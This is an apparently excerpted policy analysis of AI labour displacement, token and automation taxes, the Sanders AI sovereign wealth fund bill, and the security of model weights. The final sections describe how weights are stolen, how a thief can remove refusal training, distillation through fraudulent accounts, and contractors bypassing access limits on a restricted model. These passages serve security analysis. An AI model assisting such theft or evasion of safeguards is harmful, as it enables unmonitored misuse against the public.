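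Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the decline against public data in November. In employer records, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. But the same calculation gives 15% to 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before generative AI. The main difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns. Household survey data gave a decline of about 12% with one method and close to zero with another. Of the firm-level studies they cite, one found slower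 junior hiring at US firms that adopted AI, while another found no such effect in Denmark.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate job cuts attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it misses jobs they quietly left unfilled. It could also be too high, since companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

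The lull may not last. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

This evidence mostly covers AI that does part of a job, so we can't infer much from it about full replacement. If software takes over nine of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the firm still needs a bookkeeper for the tenth, and that bookkeeper is worth more because each one now gets more done. Once the software can do the tenth task too, the firm doesn't need a bookkeeper. Employment could therefore hold up for years and then drop quickly, and payroll data from before the drop wouldn't give much warning of it.

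### Licences, taxes, schedules and public rental

A government could require a licence to use AI workers in a given occupation, or ban them from it. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on AI with a physical body, suggested that policymakers consider putting some domains entirely off-limits. A ban on AI bookkeepers would protect bookkeepers' jobs, but customers would keep paying for $60,000 bookkeepers. If the government issued a small number of licences, bookkeeping would stay nearly as expensive because most firms would still employ people, and each licence holder would gain about $54,000 a year per AI worker. Auctioning the licences would bring most of that money to the state. Employers could get round either rule by renaming the job. One human bookkeeper might sign off the work of fifty AI "assistants", and an inspector would have to decide whether that person was really doing the bookkeeping.

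Several tax proposals target tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever yields more. The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue and rise once unemployment passed 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money raised would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

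The 3% tax on the $6,000 AI worker comes to $180. Even if the AI company passed on the full tax, the employer would pay $6,180 and still replace the person. A tax would have to reach $54,000, nine times the price of the AI, to stop the replacement. The proposed starting rates would hardly change prices, so the tax would support employment mainly by paying for new jobs.

Supporters also want to correct a bias in the tax system. Casar argued that an employer who automates a job saves on payroll taxes, because "we currently tax wages but not AI". The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes these taxes, denied that the tax code favours automation, arguing that firms can fully deduct wages from taxable profits but can't always do so with equipment. That argument is stronger for a factory robot than for a rented AI worker, whose fee a firm can normally deduct in full. But the employer's half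 of the payroll tax on $60,000 in wages is only $4,590, so removing the bias would change very few decisions when the AI is $54,000 cheaper.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when a consumer buys the final service and would exempt business use, because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less productive. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, adopted the same exemption for their token tax, although they presented the tax as a way to remove the incentive to choose AI over people. An employer that rents an AI bookkeeper is a business user, so the tax would not change its incentive to choose AI over a person.

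Evasion depends on where the AI runs. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the AI companies' token counts, but a firm that runs a free model on its own computers has no cloud provider, and they list this as an unsolved problem. Casar's bill would make such a firm pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. A tax inspector would have to establish why the firm was running the model. A tax at the place of use does have one advantage over public ownership, since it also works in countries with no AI companies to own.

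Slower adoption would give people time to adjust. If no employer could replace more than 5% of its posts a year, replacing its whole workforce would take at least twenty years, and many of its staff would retire before AI replaced them. Prices would fall equally slowly. The rule would have to cover hiring as well as layoffs, because the payroll evidence suggests that employers adjust mainly by not hiring. The layoff tax on Ramzanali's list would miss an employer that stopped recruiting but never fired anyone. A new company could also start with only AI workers and undercut older firms still following the schedule.

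A public agency could instead be the only legal source of AI workers and rent them out at set fees. Suppose it bought them for $6,000 and charged $40,000. It would make $34,000 on the bookkeeping job and the employer would save $20,000, while jobs that paid less than $40,000 would stay with people. The markup works like a tax, except that officials can vary it by occupation without a new law. The weakness is that the agency needs a monopoly. If employers could rent from a private company for $6,000 or run a free model themselves, few would pay $40,000, so the state would have to police private use as strictly as under a ban.

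An agency that built its own AI would also have to keep up with private developers. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicted that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished", citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov. Buying AI from private companies would avoid that problem but leave them the $5,000 margin.

### The case against slowing adoption

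Every rule that keeps someone in a $60,000 job that an AI could do for $6,000 makes something more expensive than it needs to be. Such rules also prevent work that nobody would buy at the old price. A corner shop that could never afford a full-time human bookkeeper might well pay $6,000 for an AI one, and a ban on AI bookkeepers would deprive the shop of that service without saving anybody's job.

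The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposed a tax on compute, arguing that workers can benefit from a growing economy even if capital's share grows faster. This can happen in the task model, as in the case where labour's share falls to 50% while total wages rise from 60 to 65. This requires output to grow enough to offset labour's smaller share, though, and the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones whose wages rise.

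The output lost to a delay depends on what the displaced worker would do next. If the bookkeeper would find a $45,000 job, each year of delay costs the economy $44,000. The government would do better to allow the replacement, tax some of the gain and make up the worker's $15,000 loss. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October 2026 on a proposal that follows this approach, Senator Ron Wyden's plan to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. If there is no other job, delay barely reduces output from work that people already do, and the case against slowing adoption is much weaker.

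Work can also move abroad. If one country bans AI bookkeepers, a foreign firm can use them to keep the same books for, say, $10,000. The country then loses the job anyway, along with the tax on the employer's saving. A ban would work better for nurses or electricians, who have to be on site. A consumption tax avoids part of this problem because it can apply to imported services as well as domestic ones.

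*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that slowing AI adoption could benefit even business owners. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the saving but bears only a small part of the resulting fall in spending, because the worker bought mostly from other firms. In its model, firms therefore automate more than is good for their owners as a group. A tax on automation fixes this, but a universal basic income or giving workers shares in the companies does not. The problem is less serious if customers and shareholders spend what they gain, or if displaced workers soon find new jobs.

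Nobody knows yet how quickly AI workers would replace people's income. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) concluded that any fixed policy is too fragile, because even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. That favours rules that respond to events, such as a tax rate that rises with unemployment, over a permanent ban or an unconditional subsidy. Even such a rule may respond late if employers cut back on hiring long before the unemployment rate rises.

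## Public shares in AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits to tax yet, but their shares are already valuable because investors expect profits later. A government that held some of those shares would have part of that value now. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the government should make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund.

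### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a plan for public shares in AI companies, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, AI models or advanced robotics. A model would count if its developer used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training methods improve.

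These categories cover far more than the labs. Nvidia would owe the tax because its chips go into AI data centres. So would a maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected in *An End to AI Competition* that the tax would probably reach beyond the industry's leading firms. A startup just below the threshold would also have a strong reason to delay new sales, since one more customer could make its owners lose half the company.

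A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to split them, and only the AI part would owe the tax. After the split, the AI company couldn't run, finance or invest in any other kind of business, or belong to a company that did. On a plain reading, Amazon couldn't keep its 14.6% of Anthropic, because Amazon also has non-AI businesses, such as selling groceries. Google would have to determine within the same 90 days whether a search engine that writes AI answers counts as an AI business.

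Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. The bill requires enough new shares for the fund to own 50% of the total afterwards, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. The sponsor's summary describes the tax as "50 percent of their equity", which could also be read as requiring only 50 new shares. The fund would then own 50 out of 150, or a third of the company.

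Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but no money would come into the company, so a share worth $10 before the tax would be worth about $5 after it. Shareholders could challenge the tax in court on constitutional grounds. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%, and one that moved its headquarters abroad would usually still owe the tax if it kept the same owners or managers.

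The fund would receive shares of every class a company has. At Anthropic, it would get a second copy of the founders' special share, and presumably half of the 50.1% of votes that the founders' share now carries.

The tax is also less of a one-time payment than its name suggests. Whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, half of it belonging to the fund, and sells new shares for $10 billion to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion and the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the old private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.

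Those shareholders would gain from the sale only if the data centre were worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost. Borrowing the money wouldn't trigger the tax, so companies would probably take on more debt. That debt would be dangerous if the expected revenue never arrived.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for putting these goals ahead of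 profit.

With exactly half of the votes, the fund could veto decisions such as a merger, but if all the other shareholders opposed the fund's own proposal, the vote would tie. Many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win.

### The $1,000 payment

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that a yearly payout of 5% of the fund could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people. But the estimate assumes that Congress would spend the whole payout on direct payments and none on health care, education or housing, which the bill also lists as uses.

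If a half share is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion together. OpenAI is valued at about $850 billion, so half of it would provide only about $62 a person each year. Most of the $1,000 would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud businesses.

The source of the cash is less clear. The payout depends on the market value of the fund's shares, but shares produce cash only when a company pays a dividend or the fund sells them. Other shareholders would normally receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) put projected AI investment in the US at close to $600 billion for 2026. If the companies instead paid dividends of 1% of their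 value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. The bill bars any payout that would require a sale, but it doesn't forbid the commission from choosing to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its holding in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten, and the public would lose votes with each sale.

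The payment would also fall with share prices. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service noted that past investment booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in market corrections.

| Fall in share prices | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| 25% | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $765 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
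| 75% | $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $255 |

These figures assume that prices stay low for a full year. The bill bases the payout on the average of the fund's month-end values, so if prices halved midway through the year, the payout would still be $262.5 billion, or 7.5% of the fund's remaining value.

Sanders's office claimed that if the companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the companies fell from $14 trillion to $7 trillion, the public fund would lose $3.5 trillion, as much as the private shareholders. A family of four would receive about $2,040 less a year. If Congress had spent the money on clinics instead, it would have to close some or find $175 billion elsewhere.

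The bill forbids the fund from bailing out a failing AI company, but it doesn't stop Congress from doing so with other money. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warned that a government with a large stake would have reasons never to let the companies fail.

Korinek and Lockwood's insurance argument implies that a fall in the fund's value would be easier to bear if AI had disappointed and people still had their jobs. The insurance would work less well if an AI crash caused a recession, because people could lose their wages and part of their payment at the same time.

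Sanders's office cited Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska has saved surplus oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976, and the fund holds $91 billion, according to Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years. It has paid residents a dividend since 1982, but the amount varies a lot, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2026 dividend is $1,200. Norway set up its fund in 1990, and it now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, as Prospect reported. The Sanders fund would start with about $20,400 per person.

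Oil gave both governments cash to invest. Norway used it to buy shares in thousands of companies, so that the country would depend less on oil. The Sanders fund would start with shares in a single industry, including some in companies that have never made a profit. To spread its risk as Norway has, it would have to sell many of those shares and lose the votes that come with them.

### Payment for human knowledge

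Sanders presents the tax partly as repayment. The bill's findings describe AI as "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's collective intelligence, including its books, songs, computer code and conversations. On this view, the public supplied an essential ingredient and should share in the proceeds, much as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue.

The premise is hard to deny, because nobody could train a language model without human writing. But chips and engineers are essential too, so being essential can't determine how much a supplier should get, and the argument supports a 5% stake as well as it supports a 50% one.

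The argument also applies to many other businesses. A drug company relies on centuries of published science and repays the public through ordinary taxes. Supporters can reply that AI competes with the people it learned from. An illustrator may lose work to a model trained on their drawings, whereas a chemist loses nothing when a drug company uses their paper.

That is a good argument for paying illustrators, but the bill doesn't single them out. A novelist whose books went into the training data would get the same payment as someone who has never written anything. Licence fees would match payment to contribution better where a work has a known owner, but they would be nearly useless for the millions of forum posts and old letters whose individual contributions are too small to measure. For that material, an equal payment to everyone seems fair enough.

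But "everyone" would then have to include people outside the US. Models learned from writers in Lagos and Paris as well as Ohio, and according to the bill's findings, AI's wealth "must benefit humanity". Yet the payments would go only to people in the US. If the $350 billion were shared among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get about $42.

The shares that companies would give up are also a poor match for what they owe for using public knowledge. Nvidia's AI business would give up half of its shares mainly for designing chips, while a lab that trained on the same books as OpenAI but sold only $150 million of AI would give up nothing. Unlike oil, which is gone once a company burns it, a book is still available to others after a model has learned from it. The argument is a reason for AI companies to give something back, but they could do that through taxes, free models or shares.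 Insurance against lost wages is a stronger reason to choose shares.

### Smaller stakes

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that talks on his plan for a 5% government stake in each leading lab were still very preliminary in July 2026, and that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $124 per American. A yearly payout of 5% of that amount would give each person about $6.

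Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes rather than a compulsory tax. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware. Income from the government's existing shareholdings goes to the government without being set aside for a specific purpose, and Schena found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lost work to AI.

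In August 2025, the administration agreed to acquire 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). The government got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, with no seat on the board.

By April 24, 2026, those shares were worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). The $27 billion gain, about $79 per American, is unrealized until the government sells, and The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* noted that nobody had set out a plan to sell. The Intel deal is only one of about 30 such deals since January 2025, so its success is weak evidence about the policy as a whole.

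The government mainly gained power at US Steel. It received a "golden share" with special governance rights as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A golden share in an AI lab could let the government block a dangerous release while private shareholders kept the profits.

Governments can also buy shares with public money, in which case the public can lose what it paid. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI startups. Chinese state-backed funds have invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often gaining some rights over company decisions.

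| | Stake | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50%, compulsory | Half of each class, with board seats | Introduced June 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's offer | 5%, voluntary | No terms set | Early talks as of July 2026 |
| Trump's AI stakes | Voluntary, size not set | No terms set | No details public as of July 2026 |
| Intel | 9.9% | Passive, no board seat | Agreed August 2025 |
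| US Steel | Golden share | Special governance rights | Granted when the sale won approval |

When the text of the Sanders bill came out, Roll Call (2026) judged that it had little chance in a Republican Congress. A bill expires if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of its two-year term, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his in 2027.

### When the regulator is a shareholder

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI was therefore offering shares to a government with power over its products. Even if nobody intended a bargain, the government would have a financial interest in any later decision on whether to limit an OpenAI release, as Axios pointed out.

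This conflict grows with the size of the stake. Suppose regulators are considering a safety rule that would lower AI share prices by 10%. The Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $102. Voters would notice the smaller payment but not the cyberattack the rule had prevented.

The government already has a similar interest through taxes, since it takes 21% of a company's taxable profits. A 5% stake would add about 4 cents for each dollar of profit before tax, and a 50% stake nearly 40 cents. Governments that tax banks still manage to regulate them. But shares are probably a greater temptation than taxes, because their price can fall on the day a regulator announces a rule, while lost tax revenue shows up later and is hard to trace to any particular decision.

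Owning shares in an AI company shouldn't change the decision of a government that counts the full risk. In the earlier example, releasing a model early earned the company $5 billion but carried an expected loss to society of $20 billion. A government that owned half the company would gain at most $2.5 billion from the release, so it should still refuse. The danger comes from officials who ignore part of the damage, perhaps because it would happen abroad or after the next election.

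A government that owned part of only one lab could also profit by hindering that lab's competitors, for example by delaying Claude if it held shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the labs, as Altman suggested, would remove that motive, but the government would still gain from being lenient with the whole industry.

The US government has already tied its income to a security decision. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, so it collects $150 million for every $1 billion of chips it lets them sell there.

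Under the Senate bill, commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. These safeguards make it harder for a company to corrupt a commissioner, but they don't affect the president and Congress, who make the rules for AI companies and would want credit for the payments.

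Another safeguard would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. Without this rule, a fund that owned half of every lab could profit by discouraging them from competing on price. But the rule could also make AI less safe, because a joint pause in training might count as coordination. An owner of half of every lab would have less reason to race than the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it would care much less about which lab won. The rule could stop the commission from using its votes to slow all the labs down.

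A government that wants only the income could take shares without votes, as the US government did in practice with Intel, and place them in a fund outside the agencies that regulate AI. But its officials would still know that strict rules lower the fund's value. Putting the shares into children's accounts wouldn't solve this conflict of interest, since millions of parents would then want AI share prices to rise.

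Some conservatives have the opposite worry, that politicians would use public shares to run the companies. A policy group linked to former Vice President Mike Pence warned that Trump's proposed sovereign wealth fund would backfire under a Democratic president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pence Lobbies Congress Against Trump Proposal in Escalating Feud* (2025). Sanders wants his proposed fund to influence the companies, and the bill would let the fund's directors hold back a profitable model to protect public safety. But they would also have to promote financial solvency, and the bill doesn't rank the two goals. If a struggling lab needed revenue from a risky model to survive, the directors would have to choose between solvency and safety.

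## Protecting models from theft and misuse

Taxes, permits and board seats give a government power over a model only while the developer controls who can use it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model unmonitored on other computers. The thief can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) explained in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres.

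Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Where a company is exposed

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. An employee may take a bribe, give in to blackmail or be a spy who applied for the job. Hackers can enter the network with a stolen password or through a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. Suppliers, from cloud providers to the firms that label training data, may also have access and weaker security. One break-in at the password company LastPass started with an out-of-date media program on an employee's personal computer.

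The size of a frontier model gives some protection against theft. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief can copy them in about half an hour at a gigabyte per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes per second, the same theft takes more than two days, which gives the company more time in which it may detect the transfer.

The know-how behind a model is much harder to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training method. Thiergart recalled a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from the company.

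### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
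| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

SL4 security protects a model against a leading state's ordinary operations, while SL5 also protects it against the handful that the state gives top priority. Each leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet.

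Outsiders can only estimate how well the companies protect their models. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. About a year later, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its security program protected weights against most non-state attackers. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff devices run only pre-approved software. Anthropic excluded state hackers with advanced methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic was aiming lower than SL3 on this point. The company kept these exclusions in its next report and said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers, according to rud.is'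 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has set a July 2027 target for a broad security upgrade.

Keeping a model off the market doesn't protect it from theft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one such model. Attack Surface AI argued that companies should protect their internal models first, because these include their most capable systems and versions without safeguards.

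### What a state could add, and the price

Theft of a model's weights can also harm people outside the company that developed it, for instance if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argued that market forces alone won't solve the problem. RAND expected that reaching that level (SL5) would probably take help from the national security community.

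Security clearances let a government vet lab staff more thoroughly than a company can, by searching intelligence files and investigating foreign contacts and debts. But Thiergart considered the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry. It is also normally open only to citizens, and Thiergart informally estimated that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, including some in jobs that nobody else could fill. A lab that required clearances immediately might lose those people and their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

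Counterintelligence slows research less. An agency that intercepts foreign messages may learn that spies are trying to recruit a particular engineer and can warn the lab. But it may also suspect innocent people. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which looked for economic spies from 2018 to 2022, ended after several cases against academics collapsed.

Classified sites offer the strongest protection and disrupt research the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected that protecting know-how from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Staff would know only what their own task required. A researcher studying why a model lies might need the weights, training data and training code but be allowed to see only one of them. Thiergart thought that strict separation would reduce productivity too much, and that few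 engineers would agree to move to a desert site.

Outside researchers would probably lose the most. A university team without clearances couldn't enter the site, and people inside couldn't freely publish the flaws they found. Anthropic already supplies Claude Gov, a version of its model, on secret and top-secret government clouds, so a state can provide classified facilities without owning the company. Anthropic said it did not monitor how people used Claude Gov there.

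### One target or four

A single project would give thieves fewer places to attack. Suppose four labs each have an independent 20% chance of having their model weights stolen over some period. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the chance of at least one theft is 59%. If one theft does as much damage as four, a single project is safer as long as its own risk is below 59%, which is almost three times the risk at any one of the labs.

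The weakness of this argument is that attackers would target a single project more heavily than they would any one of several labs. Suppose each of the four labs has a 20% risk because it faces four serious attempts, each with a 5.4% chance of success. If the labs merge, keep the same security and face all sixteen attempts, the risk is still 59%. Merging helps only if it makes each attempt less likely to succeed or reduces the number of attempts.

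| | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Four independent labs, 20% each | 59% |
| One project, same security, all sixteen attempts | 59% |
| One project, each attempt half as likely to succeed | 36% |
| The same project, with twice as many attempts | 59% |
| Four independent labs, 10% each | 34% |

Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) gives reasons to expect that a single project would have better security but face more attacks. It would have more money for security and closer access to government expertise. But it would also be a more valuable target, partly because it could combine the labs' compute, and foreign states might attack before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs did. The essay reaches no firm conclusion about the overall effect on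 theft.

The last row of the table shows the main alternative, in which a government requires better security at all four labs and halves each one's risk. The single project would then be safer only if its own risk were below 34%.

The four risks may not be independent either. Labs use some of the same cloud providers, chips and free software, and engineers move between them. If there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw leads to theft from all four labs at once, and each lab's total risk is still 20%, the chance of at least one theft is 44%. If every theft hit all four labs, the chance would be 20%, and the single project would need a risk below 20% to make theft less likely. Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for merging, although a thief who exploited one would get four models.

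The risk also depends on who the thief is. Every lab's security matters against a criminal gang, which could do plenty of harm with even the weakest of the four models, while a state that wants to win a race needs only the best one. Davidson and Hadshar thought a single project was more likely to keep weights away from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

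### The state's own leaks

Governments have lost some of their most dangerous secrets, which casts doubt on the comparison's assumption so far that a state-run project would be harder to rob. Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, was a remote, fenced site under military guard. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team there, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the site, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949, years earlier than the CIA had thought likely.

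A rule that admitted only US citizens would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

Even after it had the bomb design, the Soviet Union needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips, so a leak from an AI project could do damage much faster.

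The US National Security Agency lost control of its own hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them online in August 2016. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix a month before the tool came out, but many organizations hadn't installed it. In May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. According to RAND, it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A month later, another malicious program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

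Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. The CIA also lost hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2017. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer over the leak. Clearances had not stopped him, just as the checks at Los Alamos had not stopped Fuchs or Hall.

This record shows that we can't treat a state project as nearly theft-proof. A project that relied on clearances and physical barriers would still need to limit what any one trusted person could copy. The record doesn't show that governments are worse at keeping secrets than companies are, because intelligence agencies face the most capable attackers in the world and the public never hears about the secrets they keep.

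### Who could use Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to prevent a wave of cyberattacks on banks, power grids and hospitals.

Attack Surface AI reports that the restriction failed on the day the program began, when an unauthorized group reached the model through a contractor's access. In what appears to be an account of the same incident, rud.is reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic could cut them off because they hadn't obtained the weights, and it did so within 90 minutes of finding out.

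The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argued that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic had conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That is a good reason for somebody to control access, but it doesn't establish whether a government would have chosen better.

Under public ownership, officials rather than Anthropic would have decided who got access first, and they would probably have chosen differently. They could have put hospitals, water companies and allied governments ahead of large technology firms without having to worry about lost sales. They could also have waited longer before a wider release than Anthropic, which launched Fable 5 with extra safeguards in June.

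But a government has a reason to leave flaws unfixed, because its spies can use them. The NSA, for example, kept quiet about the Windows flaw for years. If a government had owned Mythos, it might have fixed the flaws that threatened its own networks and left others unfixed so it could break into foreign ones. Private ownership doesn't remove this temptation. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the Glasswing partners could report flaws to software makers without asking an intelligence agency first.

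Government ownership alone wouldn't have prevented the contractor incident, since governments use contractors too. A classified project would probably have given fewer contractors access, but it might also have kept the incident secret, whereas Anthropic included it in a public report.

### What secrecy cannot stop

Even if a company keeps its weights safe, another developer can partly copy its model through distillation, which means training a new model on the original model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic identified distillation campaigns from seven Chinese labs. Anthropic said that one of the labs, Moonshot AI, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary customer might send.

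All seven labs targeted models on general sale rather than the restricted Mythos, which suggests that restricting access makes copying harder. It may also shift the danger to theft of model weights, which, as rud.is notes, becomes more attractive as companies close the easier routes.

Restricting the strongest model doesn't prevent misuse of weaker ones. Anthropic (2026) described malicious cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that none had used Fable or Mythos. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, its less capable models.

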